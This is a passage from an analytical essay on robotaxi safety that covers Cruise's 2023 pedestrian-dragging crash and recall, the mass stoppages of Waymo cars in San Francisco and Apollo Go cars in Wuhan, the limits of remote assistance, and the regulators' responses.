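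Koopman proposes the stricter condition that the car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. He thinks a short wait for remote assistance is justified even if it blocks traffic. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to months of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads. The only reason given in the published reports is that the car was meant to reach a minimal-risk condition. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a safety driver would have noticed running someone over and could have kept the car from moving.

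His condition would have worked here without better sensors, because the software was already treating the collision as one with a person. The design still allowed the car to drive off after a side impact with a person, so the rule was at fault as well as the diagnosis. The drawback of a stricter rule is that the car may have to wait in the road until someone checks, even if a passer-by has only slapped the door hard enough to register as a collision.

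Motorways probably need an exception, but the car would then have to diagnose the collision again, because it might have hit a motorcyclist who is now underneath it. Designers could reduce this problem by relying more on data from before the impact, such as the type of road and the people the car was tracking. If the car has lost track of one of those people, it should treat that person as still nearby.

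### What the recall changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify a shutdown. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a defect that could make a car pull over, when it should stay still, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. NHTSA, the federal regulator, notes in its recall summary that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. The recall covers 950 driving systems, all of which had the defect.

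Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have one to ten such crashes annually, too many for its designers to dismiss as an edge case.

For the recall, Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and selects the response. It stated that with this update, the taxi would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the recall report how the new software chose a response, or whether the car would now wait for a person's approval before moving. The report therefore does not show how well the updated software would handle a different collision that it misdiagnosed.

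In its blog post, Cruise accepts that the software misread the collision, but treats the Nissan's driver, who fled, as the first cause. Koopman agrees that the driver behaved badly, but objects that blaming the driver, even fairly, doesn't identify what the robotaxi should do better. Other people will keep causing crashes, and a driverless car has to respond sensibly when they do.

### The disclosure failure and what came afterwards

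By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Those who briefed state and federal regulators played or tried to play a video of it over poor internet connections, but didn't mention the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The chief executive had resigned by then, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company also dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

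General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and combine Cruise's technical team with its own to work on driver assistance.

International rules still only partly address movement after a collision. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a vehicle to remain stopped after a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Even if that requirement had applied to the taxi, it would not have kept it still, because the taxi first stopped before the manoeuvre. According to the United Kingdom, the UN rules adopted in June 2026 still don't settle what a system must do after stopping.

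## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

The Cruise taxi did harm by moving when it should have stayed still, but stopping can also cause trouble. A robotaxi that stops because its software can't determine what to do usually delays a few drivers. In San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan in March 2026, one event in each city stopped many robotaxis at about the same time.

### The power cut in San Francisco

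On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had prepared for dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is making the safest choice.

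This worked early in the outage, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. By evening, requests were arriving faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Police were directing traffic at some junctions by then, so treating those junctions as four-way stops was no longer correct.

Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), which adds up to at least 53 hours. The total may be much higher. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation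 authority. People had to go and retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

Waymo's protocol was to take passengers to their destinations, so it didn't suspend the service immediately. It suspended it only after the utility's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. It then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Operations and software are hard to separate here, because Waymo had programmed the cars to send these requests. Waymo says it introduced them early on as a precaution and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It had assumed that only a few cars would need an answer at once.

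Waymo's main remedy is a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the hearing, it also described extra training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

### How the backlog grows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. These figures date from February 2026, not the night of the power cut, and Waymo has not said how often its cars sent requests that night, so the following example is only an illustration.

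Suppose that each assistant takes 30 seconds to answer a request, and that 1,000 cars each send one every five minutes:

requests answered: 70 × 2 = 140 per minute

requests arriving: 1,000 / 5 = 200 per minute

growth of the backlog: 200 − 140 = 60 per minute

The backlog grows by 60 requests a minute at first, then more slowly, because a car waiting at one junction doesn't reach the next and so sends no new request. If n cars are waiting, the others send (1,000 − n) / 5 requests a minute. When n reaches 300, that rate falls to 140, which is the number answered each minute. The backlog therefore levels off with about 300 cars standing in the road, each for a little over two minutes at a time.

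The result depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If congestion makes the scenes harder to judge and each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, about 650 cars end up waiting, for more than nine minutes each. At 30 seconds an answer, 100 assistants could keep up with the original 200 requests a minute. The existing 70 could keep up if the cars sent 30 per cent fewer requests, so Waymo's software update could help as much as hiring. There is hardly any queue until requests exceed what the assistants can handle, so months of normal service give little warning of what will happen above that limit.

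The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request first achieves nothing, because it can't move until the other car has left. Smith suspects that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than a shortage of assistants alone would have, but he calls this speculation.

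### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and later said nobody was hurt. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

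Fortune (2026) reports that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, a figure that comes from press reports, not the police. The officer said that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

On 1 April, while the cause was still under investigation, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". This doesn't show which part failed, or whether the cars stopped by design after losing a shared service or the fault disabled them. Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

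Information about what regulators did next also comes from press reports. On 29 April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding to more cities. It also reported that Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was suspended during a local investigation. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* says that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that three ministries had not responded to questions.

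In San Francisco, more assistants or fewer requests would have shortened the queue. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost a central system, they would have needed a way to pull over without it, and neither of those changes would have helped much.

### When many cars need the same fallback

Testing one car at a time can make stopping and waiting for help look safer than it is. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops at random times, on average once every ten hours, for three minutes. On average, five are stationary at any moment, and the chance of finding 20 or more is about one in three million. A company could prepare for 20 stopped cars and expect never to see that many.

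That calculation assumes the cars stop independently. A power cut or a failed server can stop hundreds at once, much as one fault can disable both a robot's monitor and its fallback.

The disruption can also grow faster than the number of cars. Traffic can pass one stopped car on a road with two lanes in each direction, but two stopped side by side block that direction. The stopped cars all need the same assistants, recovery crews, telephone lines and parking spaces at once. Kröger and Brettin, who otherwise consider only privately owned cars, warn that a hard shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet.

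A fleet therefore needs a fallback of its own. The company could stop taking bookings and send cars to parking places while they can still move, which Waymo did only late in the outage. In the queue example, the backlog reaches more than four-fifths of its final size within ten minutes, so the company would have to decide before it knew how long the power cut would last. If the power came back five minutes later, it would have interrupted hundreds of journeys unnecessarily.

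Smith also questions whether waiting in a traffic lane should count as a minimal-risk condition, much as the Stanford essay did. If a robotaxi just pauses there in a way a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably a more accurate label than Level 4.

### What remote assistants can and cannot do

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries can only give information or advice. If nobody answers its request, a lorry should still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the motorway.

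According to Waymo's reply to Markey, its assistants can identify something in a camera image, check whether a car is empty or suggest a path round an obstacle. The car decides whether to follow the advice. The assistants don't watch cars continuously, can't steer or brake them, and aren't there to prevent imminent collisions. A specially trained team in the United States deals with crashes and the police. It can also move a stopped car at 2 mph from a lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder, though Waymo says it has only used this tool in training. Tesla's reply describes something closer to remote driving, in which staff can command the car directly, but only when it is stationary and only at limited speed.

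About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, which a member of San Francisco's city council, the Board of Supervisors, criticised at the hearing. The median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from American centres, a trivial difference compared with a wait of several minutes. Waymo says that assistants answer within seconds on average, and that the car resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives. But that average mostly reflects ordinary days, so it gives little indication of how long answers take during a power cut.

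A remote assistant's quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, records that the car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after similar incidents.

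Senator Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The claim is more plausible when an assistant suggests a path, because the car can check it for obstacles with its own sensors. The car has much less to check an answer against when the question is one its software could not settle. In Austin, the car was already correctly waiting, and would have broken no law by staying there until the bus left.

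Waymo's remedy for the power cut shortens the queue by reducing requests, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Outsiders can't tell how much protection this removes, because Waymo gave no figure when Markey asked how often human input changes a car's plan.

Waymo also told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision even without an assistant's confirmation. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over after a collision. In a later case in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student and stopped in its lane. The student walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an assistant called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb.

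### Leaving a minimal-risk condition

Regulations say much more about how a car should stop than about how it should start again. Kröger and Brettin set out what a remote operator would have to do:

1. Find out why the car stopped and whether the cause has gone.
2. Understand the situation inside and around the car, and talk to the passengers if necessary.
3. Compare the risk of staying with the risks of rejoining traffic or "limping" to a safer place.
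4. Approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggest another for it to check.
5. Watch how the car performs once it moves, then return control to the automated system or a driver.

The best choice depends on where the car is and why it stopped:

| Position | After a fault | After reaching a limit of its design or an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | See whether the car can limp to the hard shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue |
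| Motorway hard shoulder | Compare staying with limping to the next exit | Stay, or rejoin traffic if the cause has passed |
| Lane in a town | Move aside unless the fault makes that riskier | Move aside slowly if that is less risky than staying |
| Side of a road in a town | Stay and arrange recovery if the fault remains | Rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

Moving the stopped car can make matters worse. The operator may lose the connection halfway, or a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane. Pulling out may also surprise other drivers who expected the car to stay put. Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that all of an operator's options may be unacceptable. Their scenarios cover five causes of a stop and came from two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, so the advice is expert judgement and not a measurement of risk.

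European Union rules allow a fully automated car to leave a minimal-risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. In Germany, a remote supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or propose one. In Switzerland, if the car can't leave by itself, only a physically present driver may move it. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, requires human involvement every time. Kröger and Brettin find no instructions in the rules for removing a car whose fault remains, or for a car that still drives but has lost a backup system.

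These rules suit a single car with a temporary fault better than a fleet in a power cut. The San Francisco power cut lasted for hours, so a car that had to wait for it to end would have stood in the junction all evening. Requiring a person to release each car would also create another queue. If each check took two minutes, 70 assistants would need about 23 minutes to release 800 cars, even if they had no other work and every car was fit to drive.

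### Limiting remote operation to places with a safe stop

A remote operator can help a stopped car only while the connection works. Companies often decide where to use teleoperation (remote driving or remote assistance) based on the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues consider this a poor basis for safety. A company can fit its cars with two radio links, but it doesn't control the masts or how many other people are using them.

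One proposal would allow teleoperation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre using a dedicated system that needs neither the operator nor the remote connection. For example, an operator could guide a car through a construction site only if the car could still stop acceptably after losing the connection halfway. Otherwise, the site would be off limits to remote operation as well as to the automation. Under ISO 23793-1, by contrast, the manoeuvre is a function of the automated driving system, which was not designed to drive in the construction site.

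Brettin and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an example but report no road test. The dedicated system would be hard to build because it has to perceive its surroundings well enough to choose a good place to stop. The proposal would matter most in an emergency that knocks out mobile masts just as cars begin to need more help. Smith raises this possibility for San Francisco, although Waymo attributes the delays there to the backlog. But a car that waits several minutes for an answer is in much the same position as one that has lost its connection, so designers could apply the same test to both.

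### Blocked emergency services and the regulators' response

During the power cut, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative told the state regulator of a "small number of instances". That is consistent with the city's count, but blocking even a few ambulances and fire engines can lead to deaths.

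The city also struggled to reach Waymo. City emergency managers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one manager spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the city's emergency department complained that its responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. SFCTA confirms that first responders removed cars at least twice. At the hearing, Waymo accepted that it relied on first responders too much.

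The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that NHTSA sent a letter to developers of driverless vehicles on 8 July 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to signs of danger such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told developers to focus on fixing this immediately and planned to meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

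The head of NHTSA called the failure a "functional insufficiency", according to Carrier Management (2026). In safety engineering, that term means that a system can't handle a situation well enough even though nothing in it has broken. The agency threatened to use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns, but it specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

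California's rules are more concrete. The California DMV announced them on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* lists the main duties. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the vehicle manually. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company's vehicles must leave it within two minutes.

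The 30-second rule addresses the 53 minutes on hold. The two-minute rule is harder to meet in a fleet-wide failure, because a car that needs an answer before it can move has to wait for it in the zone. In the queue example, the average wait alone would use up the two minutes. The manual override then becomes important, though firefighters would again have to move the cars.

Police in California can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). CDLLife reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operating weather. Limiting fleet size could be the most direct way to deal with a backlog of cars waiting for help, if the department based the limit on how many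 cars the company can help or recover at once.

### The operators' reply and safety record

Waymo apologised at the March hearing and took responsibility for its poor communication with the city. It also told Markey that in their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It put the reduction in San Francisco at 88 per cent.

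These are the company's own comparisons, but if they are even roughly right, they are a strong argument against taking robotaxis off the road because of one evening's failure. They don't show whether the fleet is ready for the next power cut. A crash rate doesn't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, and a failure that affects hundreds of cars once a year may barely change an average over millions of ordinary miles. To judge that risk, regulators would need to know how long the cars blocked the road and how quickly Waymo can add assistants, but the company declined to tell the supervisors either.
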